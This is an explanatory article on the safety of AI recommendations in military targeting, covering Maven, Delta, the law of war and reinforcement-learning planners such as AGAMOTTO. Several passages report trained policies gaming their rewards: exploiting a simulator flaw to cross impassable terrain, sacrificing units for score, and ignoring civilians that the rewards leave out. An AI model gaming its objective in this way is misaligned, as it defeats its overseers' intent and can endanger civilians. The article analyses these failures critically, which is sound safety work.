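# Safety of AI Recommendations in Military Targeting and Fire Support

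## Where a recommendation enters a decision to use force

Armed forces decide what to attack through the targeting cycle, a repeated procedure of finding, checking, approving, attacking and assessing targets. Software now advises people at most stages. Some programs mark vehicles in drone video. Others propose targets, rank them by importance, match them with weapons or draft a whole plan. Such a program is a decision-support system, which gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person who then decides.

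Decision-support systems predate the current interest in AI. Early ones used rules that experts wrote by hand, but many now learn from data. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military, grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. Ukraine has its own systems, chiefly Delta, Kropyva and GIS Arta. In all of these, a person formally decides to attack. Judging whether such a system is safe requires knowing what the software has done before that person looks at the screen.

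### One target through the cycle

Military doctrines divide the targeting cycle differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice, the phases overlap and loop back. So far, software plays little part in setting goals, though computer wargames may influence them indirectly.

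In a hypothetical case, a drone films a truck under trees at the edge of a village, and staff suspect the truck is carrying rockets.

First, a computer-vision program detects the truck in the video and labels it. In Maven, a yellow box then appears around the object on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. An analyst with many feeds to watch will look at what has a box, and may not look at the two people sitting behind the truck, who have no box.

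Target nomination is a proposal to treat a person, object or place as a target. It goes further than detection, because "truck" is a description and "enemy rocket carrier" is a judgment about how the truck is used. The evidence may include where the truck came from, who met it and which phones traveled in it. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that compares a person's daily movements with those of suspected fighters and flags the person if the two correlate. Israel's Gospel and Lavender are the best-known reported systems for nominating targets. A nomination can be wrong even when the detection was right, for instance because the truck changed hands last week.

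The program then ranks the truck among other candidates. This ranking determines which targets a busy staff examines and how soon.

The next step a recommendation can influence is the choice of a weapon to strike the truck. In the US demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user selects a detected target and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank the candidates. These criteria favor the quickest option, which may not do the least damage to the village, so a reviewer should check whether expected civilian harm is part of the ranking or is considered only afterwards.

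An estimate of civilian harm predicts who and what the weapon would hit besides the target. Software can help by mapping nearby hospitals, power lines and waterworks, but it cannot supply facts that nobody collected, such as how many people sleep in the nearest house.

Finally, the commander may receive several courses of action from planning software, each a complete plan: strike now, wait until the truck leaves the village, or follow it to a depot. The commander can reject all of them, but may not think of a plan the software left out. Such software is arriving quickly. *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* (Amir, 2026) describes a Ukrainian system meant to cut battle planning to minutes.

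Software can continue to inform decisions during the attack by tracking the truck, and afterward by assessing from new images whether the truck was destroyed. If it wrongly reports that the truck survived, staff may order a second strike on a wreck surrounded by rescuers.

Errors at these points add up. Suppose, for illustration, that detection is right 95 percent of the time, that nomination is right in 90 percent of the cases where detection was, and that the recorded position is still current in 95 percent of the cases where both were right. All three would then be right about 81 percent of the time, so nearly one recommendation in five would contain a mistake, even though no single step fails more than one time in ten. People in the chain can catch some of those mistakes, but only if they can still see the evidence behind each step and not just its result.

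### What fire support adds

Fire support means artillery, naval gunfire or air strikes used to help forces on the ground. Colonel Andrii Zhuravlov of Ukraine's artillery described it to the news agency RBC-Ukraine as "precise and rapid fire" for units on the line of contact, in both attack and defense. When infantry are under attack, there is no time to send an analyst back to the archive, as a staff could when planning to bomb a bridge next week.

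Observers, drones and radars report targets to GIS Arta, and artillery crews mark themselves as available. An algorithm then assigns each target to a crew based on target type, position, range and the suitability of the ammunition. New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) put the time between acquiring a target and a fire mission at as little as 30 to 45 seconds. *Ukraine Conflict*, a defense-magazine account from the first months of the full-scale invasion, relayed reports that some responses had previously taken 20 minutes.

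Much of the time saved comes from removing handoffs. *Borrow What Works* (Andreasen, 2026) describes the usual American procedure, in which a sensor reports upward, an intelligence section validates the report, a headquarters sets the priority, another cell assigns the weapon, and the order travels back down. Each handoff takes time and can lose context, but it is also a point where somebody might notice that the grid reference is wrong. An army that removes four handoffs should know which errors people used to catch at those points.

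In fire support, friendly troops are often close to the target, so a mistake about their position can be as deadly as a mistake about the enemy's. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian technology charity Dignitas Ukraine, says in CEPA's *The Heart of War* that tools like Delta "have dramatically reduced friendly fire". That is plausible, since everyone sees the same map, but she offers no figures. She also sees an advantage in Delta and Kropyva working offline. However, an offline device shows friendly units where they were at the last update, so a tester would want to know how old a position can be before the program stops recommending fire near it.

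Shells, drones and aircraft also share the same airspace. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, written in late 2024, describes two parts of Delta that deal with this. Drone crews use Mission Control to enter the time, place and purpose of each flight, and at that time they were entering about 106,000 flights a month. UA DroneID distinguishes friendly drones from hostile ones. A recommendation to fire that ignores the scheduled flights may be correct about the enemy target and still endanger a friendly drone.

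### When the person only confirms

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish these weapons from decision-support systems by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person acts on it.

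The Patriot air-defense missile system uses the same hardware in its manual and "auto-fire" modes. In manual mode, an operator must order each engagement. In auto-fire mode, the system engages the selected target by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that how a system is classified depends on its configuration, rules of engagement and command, as well as the hardware.

A system may be in manual mode even though the person using it does nothing except confirm. Andreasen, who observed Delta in use while assigned to the Security Assistance Group–Ukraine, describes a sequence that can serve as a test case. Avengers, a detection program, flags a probable vehicle in a drone crew's video. A person reviews the alert, classifies the object and publishes it on a shared map with the coordinates, time, image, source and their user handle. Another unit can then attack it because the local commander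 has delegated the authority in advance.

This is decision support by any definition, and in Andreasen's account the reviewer exercises judgment, looking at the picture and deciding what the object is. Other users can contact the crew that made the record. If the reviewer instead had ten seconds for each alert, saw one cropped still and could not ask anybody anything, the system would still formally count as decision support. Yet an army could replace this reviewer with a timer that approves everything after ten seconds, and the same targets would come under fire.

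That substitution can be used to test in which cases the outcome would have been different without the person. Records of rejected recommendations help to show this, as do trials with deliberate errors among the alerts. If the person changes almost nothing, the system works as an autonomous weapon that acts after a delay, and it should meet the standard of evidence that a force would demand of an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a "passive approver". They say one way this can happen is through automation bias, which means following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants.

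When a recommendation passes through several people, the unit that fires may assume the published record has already been checked, while the reviewer assumes the firing unit will check it again.

The label still matters because international talks first focused on autonomous weapons. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute that published Blanchard and Bruun's comparison, the debate began to widen to AI in targeting, planning and intelligence analysis only in 2023.

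### Three duties in the law of war

The law binds the people who plan and carry out an attack, whatever system they use. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out the three duties that matter most here. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the duties as customary law.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is military if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. The truck qualifies while it carries rockets. It may not qualify if the enemy has abandoned it and a farmer is using it to move hay, though it looks the same from above. ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) similarly warns that software used to find temporary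 command posts may mark a peaceful gathering as enemy activity if its training data do not reflect local religious or cultural practice.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Commanders must not attack if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The law gives no formula for weighing one against the other. A program can estimate that four people are in the nearest house, but whether four deaths would be excessive depends on what the rockets would otherwise do, and deciding that they would be excessive takes a judgment about value as well as fact. The duty concerns what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so the outcome alone neither proves a breach nor excuses one.

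The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. Better software can raise the standard of what is feasible, since skipping a check is harder to justify when it takes a minute than when it takes a day. Lawyers dispute how far a commander may rely on a program's output in meeting any of the three duties.

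### What the systems in service do

Maven shows information from many sources on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS was told the number has since risen significantly. A user can go from a detected object to a choice of weapon, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Language-model tools answer questions about uploaded documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Anthropic's model Claude powered these tools at first. DefenseScoop reported that, after a dispute over the terms of use, the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October 2026. When the model is replaced, tests of the old one no longer show how the tool behaves, even if the interface stays the same.

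*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a senior Pentagon official who said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, and attributes the growth to the war with Iran, among other demands. All US combatant commands use the system, which now also supports work on logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgets, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Defense One, 2026). An agreement of October 1 gave the whole Marine Corps access, including the reserves, and officials say the system handles about 6 million pages of text a day, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The Coast Guard is also pursuing the system, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported in November.

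Delta began as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in eastern Ukraine. The defense ministry took it over in 2023, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a government platform that most of the military uses. By late 2024, soldiers were entering more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, and the Avengers software was detecting about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week in video. In August 2025, Janes reported that Denys Shmyhal, then defense minister, had announced a decree extending Delta to all levels of the armed forces and said that the forces destroyed more than 2,000 targets a day with it. Germany is set to become the first NATO country to adopt Delta, but without access to Ukraine's combat data (Mukhina, 2026, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*). Ukraine's experience will therefore be a weak guide to the performance of any detection software that Germany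 trains on other data.

Kropyva is a mapping and command program that first became popular with artillery units. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reports nearly 200,000 installations. Kropyva exchanges data with Delta, but as of late 2024 the two were not fully integrated, so their maps could show the same friendly platoon in different places.

### The case for using them

The strongest argument for using AI is that people can't look at all the data. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imaging company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a day of its images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Images that nobody reviews can show enemy launchers or children in a courtyard. Manual work also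 introduces errors, and before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

Ukraine's defense AI chief expects the advantage in warfare to go to the system that has more data, understands it better and "proposes solutions" (quoted in Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*).

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people.

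The comparison is based on the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which range from simulations to live fire against practice targets, and on interviews that Probasco's team held between June 2023 and February 2024. The exercises had no enemy shooting back or hiding among civilians. Probasco does not define "performance" when making the comparison, and says elsewhere in the study that details of the system's use are not suitable for publication. The corps's leaders judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, so the figure most likely describes how much work a cell completed. It is good evidence that software can replace a great deal of searching, copying and relaying. It includes no rate of wrong targets or estimate of civilian harm, and a headcount of the cell presumably leaves out the engineers from at least 21 companies who built and adjusted the software.

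Army leaders hoped to go further and make a thousand decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, with only one person reviewing each target, they would have 72 seconds per target.

Protection of civilians is the least documented of the benefits. Fresher images, better maps of what is near a target, a wider choice of weapons and more time to check could plausibly reduce harm to civilians. But the commander decides whether to use the time saved for checking or for more strikes. In the war with Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says was ten times what had been possible before. The Pentagon's AI chief counted 13,000 targets in 38 days. These totals do not distinguish correct targets from wrong ones, such as the school in Minab. CSIS also says that Maven speeds up decisions "without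 sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it does not cite the error rates needed to support that claim.

### Three kinds of learned system

*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues for assessing particular systems instead of AI in general, and treats intelligence processing, target nomination and weapons separately. A program's method also matters. Some decision support involves no machine learning. For example, an algorithm that assigns guns by range and ammunition can consist of fixed rules that an inspector can read line by line. In machine learning, developers write a procedure that adjusts a very large number of internal values until the program does well on examples or trials, and nobody can tell how the program will behave just by reading those values.

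A classifier sorts inputs into categories. Developers train it on examples that people have labeled, such as thousands of images marked "truck" or "no truck", and it then gives each new image a label and a score. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 percent chance that the label is right only if somebody has checked that labels with that score are right about 90 percent of the time.

A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training it can answer questions, summarize reports and draft plans. It can also write a false statement as fluently as a true one.

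A reinforcement-learning policy is a rule, learned by trial and error, that turns a state into an action. The state is the situation as the program receives it, such as the positions of friendly guns and known enemy guns and the number of shells remaining. An action is something the program can do or recommend, such as assigning a gun to a target or waiting. After each action, the program receives a reward, a number the developers define, perhaps plus ten for destroying an enemy gun and minus one for each shell fired. Training can require millions of attempts, which is impossible in a real war, so it usually takes place in a simulator, a program that returns a new state and a reward after each action. Training adjusts the policy step by step to make the total reward as large as it can. CSIS's list of Maven's basic capabilities includes computer vision and generative AI but no reinforcement-learning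 policy.

In this small example, the state does not include a village and the reward has no term for one, so the policy cannot learn to avoid hitting the houses, however long it trains.

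## What a system learns when it is trained in simulation

A reviewer can find a gap like the missing village without running the program, by reading the documents that describe its training. These should state what quantity the program maximizes or minimizes, what information it receives about each situation, and what its simulator can represent. Reviewers can check older programs that involve no learning in the same way, and those come first here because they are simpler.

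### The weapon-target assignment problem

Suppose a force has a limited number of weapons and must divide them among several targets. Each target j has a value Vⱼ. Weapon i destroys target j with probability pᵢⱼ, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 if it does not. The classical weapon-target assignment problem is to choose the assignments that minimize

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

For each target, the program multiplies the probabilities that the assigned weapons fail, which gives the probability that the target survives. It multiplies that by the target's value and adds up the results over all targets. The best assignment is the one with the lowest total.

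*On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel et al., 2026) treats the problem as one of air defense, where the targets are incoming drones, aircraft and missiles. It reports that recent methods can efficiently solve cases with more than 10,000 weapons and targets. Somebody still has to set the values Vⱼ beforehand. In the basic version, each weapon must also go to exactly one target, so the program cannot recommend holding fire. That is reasonable when missiles are already on their way, but a planner who used the same formula for strikes on ground targets would rule out holding fire even when the law requires it.

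In a small example, target A is worth 10 points and target B is worth 6. Weapon 1 destroys A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.5. Weapon 2 destroys either target with probability 0.5. Sending weapon 1 to A and weapon 2 to B leaves an expected 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5 points undestroyed, less than any other assignment would leave.

Now suppose A stands near houses. Analysts expect weapon 1 to harm two civilians there and weapon 2 to harm 0.5 on average, while neither weapon would harm anyone at B. The developers add a penalty to the formula, equal to a weight w times the expected number of civilians harmed. The best option under the formula is the one with the lowest total.

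| Assignment | Surviving value | Expected civilian harm | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 3 | Total if w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to A, 2 to B | 5 | 2 | **7** | 11 | 21 |
| Both to A | 7 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 27 |
| 2 to A, 1 to B | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 | **9.5** | 12 |
| Both to B | 11.5 | 0 | 11.5 | 11.5 | **11.5** |

The recommendation changes when w passes 2 and again when it passes 7, even though the facts about the targets, weapons and houses stay the same. A person chose w, and the mathematics cannot determine its value. At w = 3, target A is worth slightly more than three civilians. Reviewers should ask developers to state the weight in that form so that a commander or lawyer can say whether they accept it.

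Even with a weight that everyone accepts, the sum is not a test of proportionality, because enough target value can outweigh any amount of harm. If some harm must be ruled out whatever the gain, the program needs a constraint rather than a penalty.

### Rewards that come later

The basic formula covers a single moment, but in battle a shell fired now is not available in an hour, and new targets keep appearing. Pytlak and colleagues deal with this by planning some way ahead, carrying out the first part of the plan and then solving the problem again. Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy on whole sequences of decisions.

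The total that training tries to increase is the discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current decision, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 5 counts in full if it comes immediately, as about 1.8 if it comes 100 decisions later, and as about 0.03 if it comes 500 decisions later. Developers choose γ too, and it affects tactics. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study of small simulated battles in which the discount factor influenced which principles of war, such as massing forces, the learned behavior followed.

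An untrained policy acts mostly at random. If it is rewarded only for destroying an enemy unit, it may go thousands of trials without earning a reward, which leaves training with no successes to reinforce. Developers therefore add small rewards for partial progress, such as getting closer to the enemy. Each of these rewards is based on a guess about what progress looks like, and training teaches the policy to seek it as readily as the reward for the real task.

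### The artificial commander

Goecks and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, trained what they called an "artificial commander" to lead a simulated brigade. In their scenario, which they built in two simulators, a Blue force had to cross a wadi (a desert riverbed) with few crossing points and defeat a Red force on the other side.

One was StarCraft II, a commercial science-fiction strategy game. The researchers gave its units military symbols and adjusted their speeds and weapons to resemble tanks, infantry and artillery. Blue earned 10 points for crossing the wadi or destroying a Red unit, and lost 10 for retreating across the wadi or losing one of its own units. After training on 8,000 battles against the game's built-in opponent, the policy scored slightly higher than a human player and lost fewer units.

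This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparison rests on ten battles by a human player and the policy did well in a game whose balance its developers had set. The researchers took weapon ranges from open sources but estimated how much damage each unit could do and withstand, aiming to keep the fight challenging for both sides. Most units had only one weapon.

The other simulator, OpSim, was made for military planning. Blue lost half a point when one of its units was damaged and a full point when one was destroyed, and gained the same amounts for damage to Red's units. It also lost a little at every step in proportion to its distance from the goal. After 212,000 simulated battles, run over 44 hours, Blue lost an average of 0.4 units per battle, compared with about 4 under a rule-based commander written by military experts. Red's losses rose from 5.4 to 8.4 units. The policy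 achieved this by fighting only with Blue's most lethal units, which had Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and keeping vulnerable units away from the enemy.

In an early experiment, however, the policy exploited a flaw in the simulator and earned a higher reward by driving armored vehicles across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. Developers can't detect such an exploit from a high score, because the exploit helped produce it. Goecks and colleagues warn that developers often miss exploits during training and find them only by examining the policy's behavior afterwards.

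The researchers also found that policies would sacrifice units when that led to a higher final score. The StarCraft rewards encourage this because losing one Blue unit to destroy two Red ones earns a net 10 points, and the tenth such trade earns as much as the first. A human commander might refuse long before the tenth. Raising the penalty for losses helps, but the researchers say it is hard to balance against the other goals. Neither set of rewards has a term for civilians.

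### AGAMOTTO

A more recent project shows that a reward can be a poor measure of whether a policy does its job. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point that is meant to recommend courses of action to small-unit leaders. These leaders may have only a few hours to plan, so Corbett set a six-hour limit for producing a result. The training ran on one desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, to represent what a unit could have on site.

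The leader enters positions and routes in the Tactical Assault Kit, a map program that US forces already use widely, and AGAMOTTO copies them into a simulator called RIDE. A simulated squad followed the route the leader had drawn, but generating a new plan was harder.

Corbett's test took place in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California. Two squads of about ten soldiers faced each other with small arms, and the friendly squad had to destroy the enemy squad. The policy received only its own coordinates and the expected location of its objective. It had no information about where the walls were, how much ammunition was left or who else might be in the street. These were the rewards:

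| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (ends the episode as a success) | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed (ends the episode as a failure) | −5 |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Episode reaches 5,000 steps | 0 |

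The table includes a penalty for bumping into an obstacle but none for harming a civilian. The missing penalty made no difference in training, since Corbett describes nobody in the village except the two squads. It would matter if a leader used the resulting plan in a village where civilians live.

Corbett trained the policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method that encourages it to keep trying varied actions, and added a small "curiosity" bonus for exploring. The simulation ran at 50 times normal speed. Early attempts took more than eight hours. The later baseline took under four, but the friendly squad never destroyed the enemy, so Corbett trained four variants of it, each with one change. One had no curiosity bonus, another had a lower learning rate, so each training update changed the policy less, and a third learned from shorter stretches of experience. The last set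 the squad's kill and loss rewards to zero but kept the rewards for ending an episode, for distance and for collisions.

| Variant | Average return | Training time (minutes) | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 228.9 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 155.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower learning rate | 1.77 | 209.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 211.6 | 0 | 0 |
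| No squad kill or loss rewards | 2.04 | 211.0 | 1 | 0.5 |

All five variants finished within the time limit. Four earned returns between 1.77 and 8.66 without killing a single enemy. The only variant with any kills earned 2.04, but under a reduced reward, so its return is not strictly comparable with the others. Corbett also gives no spread over repeated runs, so the differences among the top three may be due to chance. Even so, a developer who chose the policy with the highest return would have chosen one that never carried out its mission.

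Corbett attributes this to training that converged too early on a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would do better. A squad that has found a safe way to collect small rewards may have to lose many firefights before it learns to win one. Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to produce usable plans in the time small units have.

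The reward table suggests a further problem that Corbett does not raise. A squad gains 0.002 points for a step toward the enemy and loses 0.0008 for a step back, so one of each returns it to where it started with a net gain of 0.0012. If every step is one decision, it can do this 2,500 times in an episode and collect 3 points without meeting anyone. In the StarCraft scenario, the penalty for retreating across the wadi equaled the reward for crossing it, so going back and forth gained nothing.

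This does not prove that Corbett's squads paced up and down. Pacing alone could earn at most 3 points, and three variants earned more than 7. Without kills, the only positive reward left in the table is the bonus for getting closer, and a return of 8.66 would require at least 4,330 decisions that earned it. Either the squads spent most of each episode approaching an enemy they never fought, or several soldiers collected the bonus at once, or the table is incomplete. The table may well be incomplete, because Corbett's text mentions a small per-step penalty that the table omits. If that penalty is larger than 0.0006, pacing loses points. A reviewer should therefore ask for the code that computes the reward as well as the table.

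Under the table's values, fighting can also earn less than not fighting. Destroying a squad of ten would earn 9.5 points, 4.5 for the individual soldiers and 5 for the squad. If two friendly soldiers died, the total would fall to 8.5, less than the 8.66 that one variant earned without a fight. (The friendly squad would also collect some bonus on its way to the battle, but victory ends the episode, so it could collect no more.) Discounting widens the gap. Corbett used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, so a victory bonus of 5 that is 500 decisions away adds about 0.03 to the return, less than the next 20 steps toward the enemy add.

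As a remedy, Corbett proposes starting from the leader's own plan. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a second program is trained to distinguish the policy's actions from those in the leader's plan, and training continues until it no longer can. This method does not use the mission rewards directly. Advantage-weighted actor-critic also starts from the leader's plan but favors actions that score well, so it would carry over any faults in the reward table. Corbett had not yet tested either method. Both would tend to produce recommendations that resemble what the leader already intended, so the leader should not treat them as an independent second opinion.

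### Misspecified rewards and misgeneralized goals

Reward misspecification means the reward gives high scores to behavior the designers did not want. AGAMOTTO's bonus for walking back and forth is an example, whether or not any squad exploited it. So are the StarCraft rewards, under which trading away units keeps raising the score no matter how many are lost. Leaving out a term, such as one for the houses in a village, is also misspecification.

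Adding the missing term requires further choices, such as which harms to count. *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* presents two reinforcement-learning models for judging whether an attack would be proportionate. One counts only physical collateral damage, and the other also counts psychological harm. Maathuis makes the same comparison with two other learning methods in *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*. Under the narrower definition, a strike that terrifies a neighborhood without injuring anyone counts as causing no psychological harm. Maathuis's models also encode rules that experts supplied, so at best they reproduce those experts' judgment, including whatever the experts overlooked.

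The best-known story about a misspecified military reward was a thought experiment, so it is not evidence of what a system learns in simulation. In 2023, news media reported that a simulated US Air Force drone had attacked its own operator because the operator kept it from earning points. The officer who had told the story then explained that nobody had run such a simulation.

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is right. The policy learns a goal that earned the reward during training but isn't the one the designers intended, and the difference appears only when the situation changes. Suppose the enemy squad in Razish always waited at the northern edge of the village during training. A policy that had learned to go north would receive the same reward as one that had learned to go to the enemy. If the enemy then moved south, the policy that had learned to go north would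 still lead the squad there and would still appear competent.

The OpSim policy kept vulnerable units safe by fighting with tanks and Bradleys, which suited that scenario. Its developers would want it to protect vulnerable units by whatever means the situation calls for, but it may have learned something closer to a rule to send the tanks. That rule could go badly against an enemy with many anti-tank weapons. Goecks and colleagues do not report a trial that would show which of the two the policy learned.

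Because the reward table may be faultless, a reviewer has to check how varied the training situations were and then look at tests in which the usual clues no longer point to the right answer. Goecks and colleagues recommend varying the terrain, forces and location during training, but they call it an open question how much variety is enough.

### A policy trained for fire support

Both US projects concern troop movement. *AI Fire Support Officer* (Lee, Eom and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to fire support. The system, from Soongsil University in Seoul and the Korean company Konan Technology, recommends which ammunition each friendly unit should fire at a target and how much.

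The policy receives the target's type, protection and remaining strength, the ammunition each friendly unit has left, the rate of resupply, and the damage the commander wants to inflict. The reward is highest when the actual damage matches the desired damage. It falls as the two diverge, twice as fast for too little damage as for too much. A recommendation that breaks an ammunition rule lowers the reward by 1 point. The reward has no term for civilians, and none of the inputs indicate whether any are nearby.

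Because the reward penalizes a shortfall in damage twice as heavily as an excess, the best policy aims high enough to exceed the commander's figure about two times in three. This assumes that the effect of a given number of shells varies and that the penalty grows in proportion to the difference from that figure. Aiming higher still would add at least as much in penalties for excess damage as it would remove in penalties for shortfalls. An army may want to err high, since a surviving enemy gun can fire again. But the reward does not count the extra shells' effects on anything except the target. Lee and colleagues' measure of success is stricter about excess damage than their reward, because it counts too much damage as a failure, just as it does too little.

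The policy learned from trials in a simulator and from recorded decisions, which it imitated only if they had earned a high enough reward. A rule-based program made the best recordings, although Lee and colleagues describe them as expert-level and close to what a sensible commander would decide. Trained with these recordings, the policy came within the allowed margin of the commander's wishes in 90.5 percent of test cases, compared with 81.6 percent when the recordings also included mediocre decisions. Two older search methods without reinforcement learning reached 56.7 and 66.2 percent.

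The policy followed some ammunition rules more reliably than others. It always obeyed a ban on using certain ammunition against certain targets. Such a ban could protect civilians, for instance by excluding shells with a wide blast, but Lee and colleagues interpret the result as avoiding waste. The policy chose the preferred ammunition for a target in 98.4 percent of cases, and in 2.1 percent it chose a type that the unit was not allowed to use. In this design, breaking a rule only lowers the score, so training can produce a policy that breaks one rule to score higher on something else.

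The 90.5 percent figure also appears to be based on the assumption that the information about the target is correct. In service, a detection program would supply much of that information from drone images. Lee and colleagues tested this program separately, and on a standard accuracy measure it scored 99.99 percent on images from the same collection as its training data and 86.68 percent on images taken by operational equipment. They do not report the accuracy of the whole process, from image to ammunition.

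### What the simulators leave out

A policy can't learn to handle anything that never happens in its simulator. In Corbett's version of RIDE, soldiers can't enter buildings or take cover in them, which removes much of what makes fighting in a village difficult. They also can't call for artillery, send scouts ahead or use drones. They move in fixed formations, and Corbett left the weather effects switched off. Corbett calls the simulator's outputs "shallow, but not necessarily useless", since they can still help a leader estimate how long a march will take or at what range a fight may begin. That is a fair claim for a planning aid, but a policy that searches the simulator for the best plan depends on it much more heavily, because it may find a plan that works only where nobody can take cover indoors.

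Damage models are also simplified. Lee and colleagues based theirs on two standard formulas. One of them, the cookie-cutter model, treats everything within a fixed radius as destroyed and everything outside it as untouched. That may be adequate for estimating how many shells a target requires, but if a developer later added civilians to the simulator, it would poorly estimate harm to people just outside the radius.

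However, a more detailed simulator, with residents, rubble and jammed radios, would run more slowly and be harder to check. Goecks and colleagues ran 12,800 StarCraft battles a day and found even this too slow, because good results took more than 40 million training steps. *Military Decision Support with Actor and Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that complex military simulators can make a policy's results harder to understand.

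Success in games does not show that this approach will work in war. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, note that competitive games usually have fixed rules and defined parameters, while realistic wargames can start in many more ways and branch more at every turn. They regard winning a game as only a first step toward showing that a program can give a commander useful insight. In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black (2024) tried to manage this complexity by arranging policies in a hierarchy similar to a military chain of command, but initial tests of the full hierarchy showed no improvement in performance.

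The measure of success can mislead too, even if the simulator is adequate. Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, trained simulated warships in the Baltic Sea with two learning methods. One method produced a policy of sailing straight at the enemy, which won 33.9 percent of its battles, lost 11.7 percent and drew the rest. The other held some ships back among the islands and spread others out to track the enemy. It won less often, but its ships survived more often, and Vasankari judged its tactics sounder. He considers the numbers unsuitable for direct comparison because they measure engagements and victories and so favor aggression. A buyer who saw only the win rates would probably have chosen the first policy.

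Vasankari also helped write a NATO research group's systematic review, in *Annals of Operations Research*, of reinforcement learning as decision support in defense and security. The group found 20 applications that met its criteria, most of them concerned with the tactical use of forces. Nearly all relied on simulators that their own researchers had built for the purpose. Many studies took some account of uncertainty in the environment, but few explained the policy's recommendations. None of the 20 applications had been validated in the real world, and none was in service.

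The review covered only public work with at least one author from the participating nations, so it can't rule out secret systems or those of other countries. It would have excluded the Korean fire-support system, for example. But its findings do mean that a reviewer has no record of field performance in the open literature to compare with a new policy. Civilian companies have used closely related methods to schedule truck drivers and locomotives, and their managers can compare each week's plan with what happened. An artillery staff can see whether a target was hit, but it can't fire the same mission again under a different plan to learn which recommendation was better.

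## Target lists from classifiers and advice from language models

A classifier learns from labeled examples and needs no simulator, so a reviewer starts by checking the labels rather than a reward function. Labels are hardest to get right in programs that nominate people as targets.

### From labels to a list

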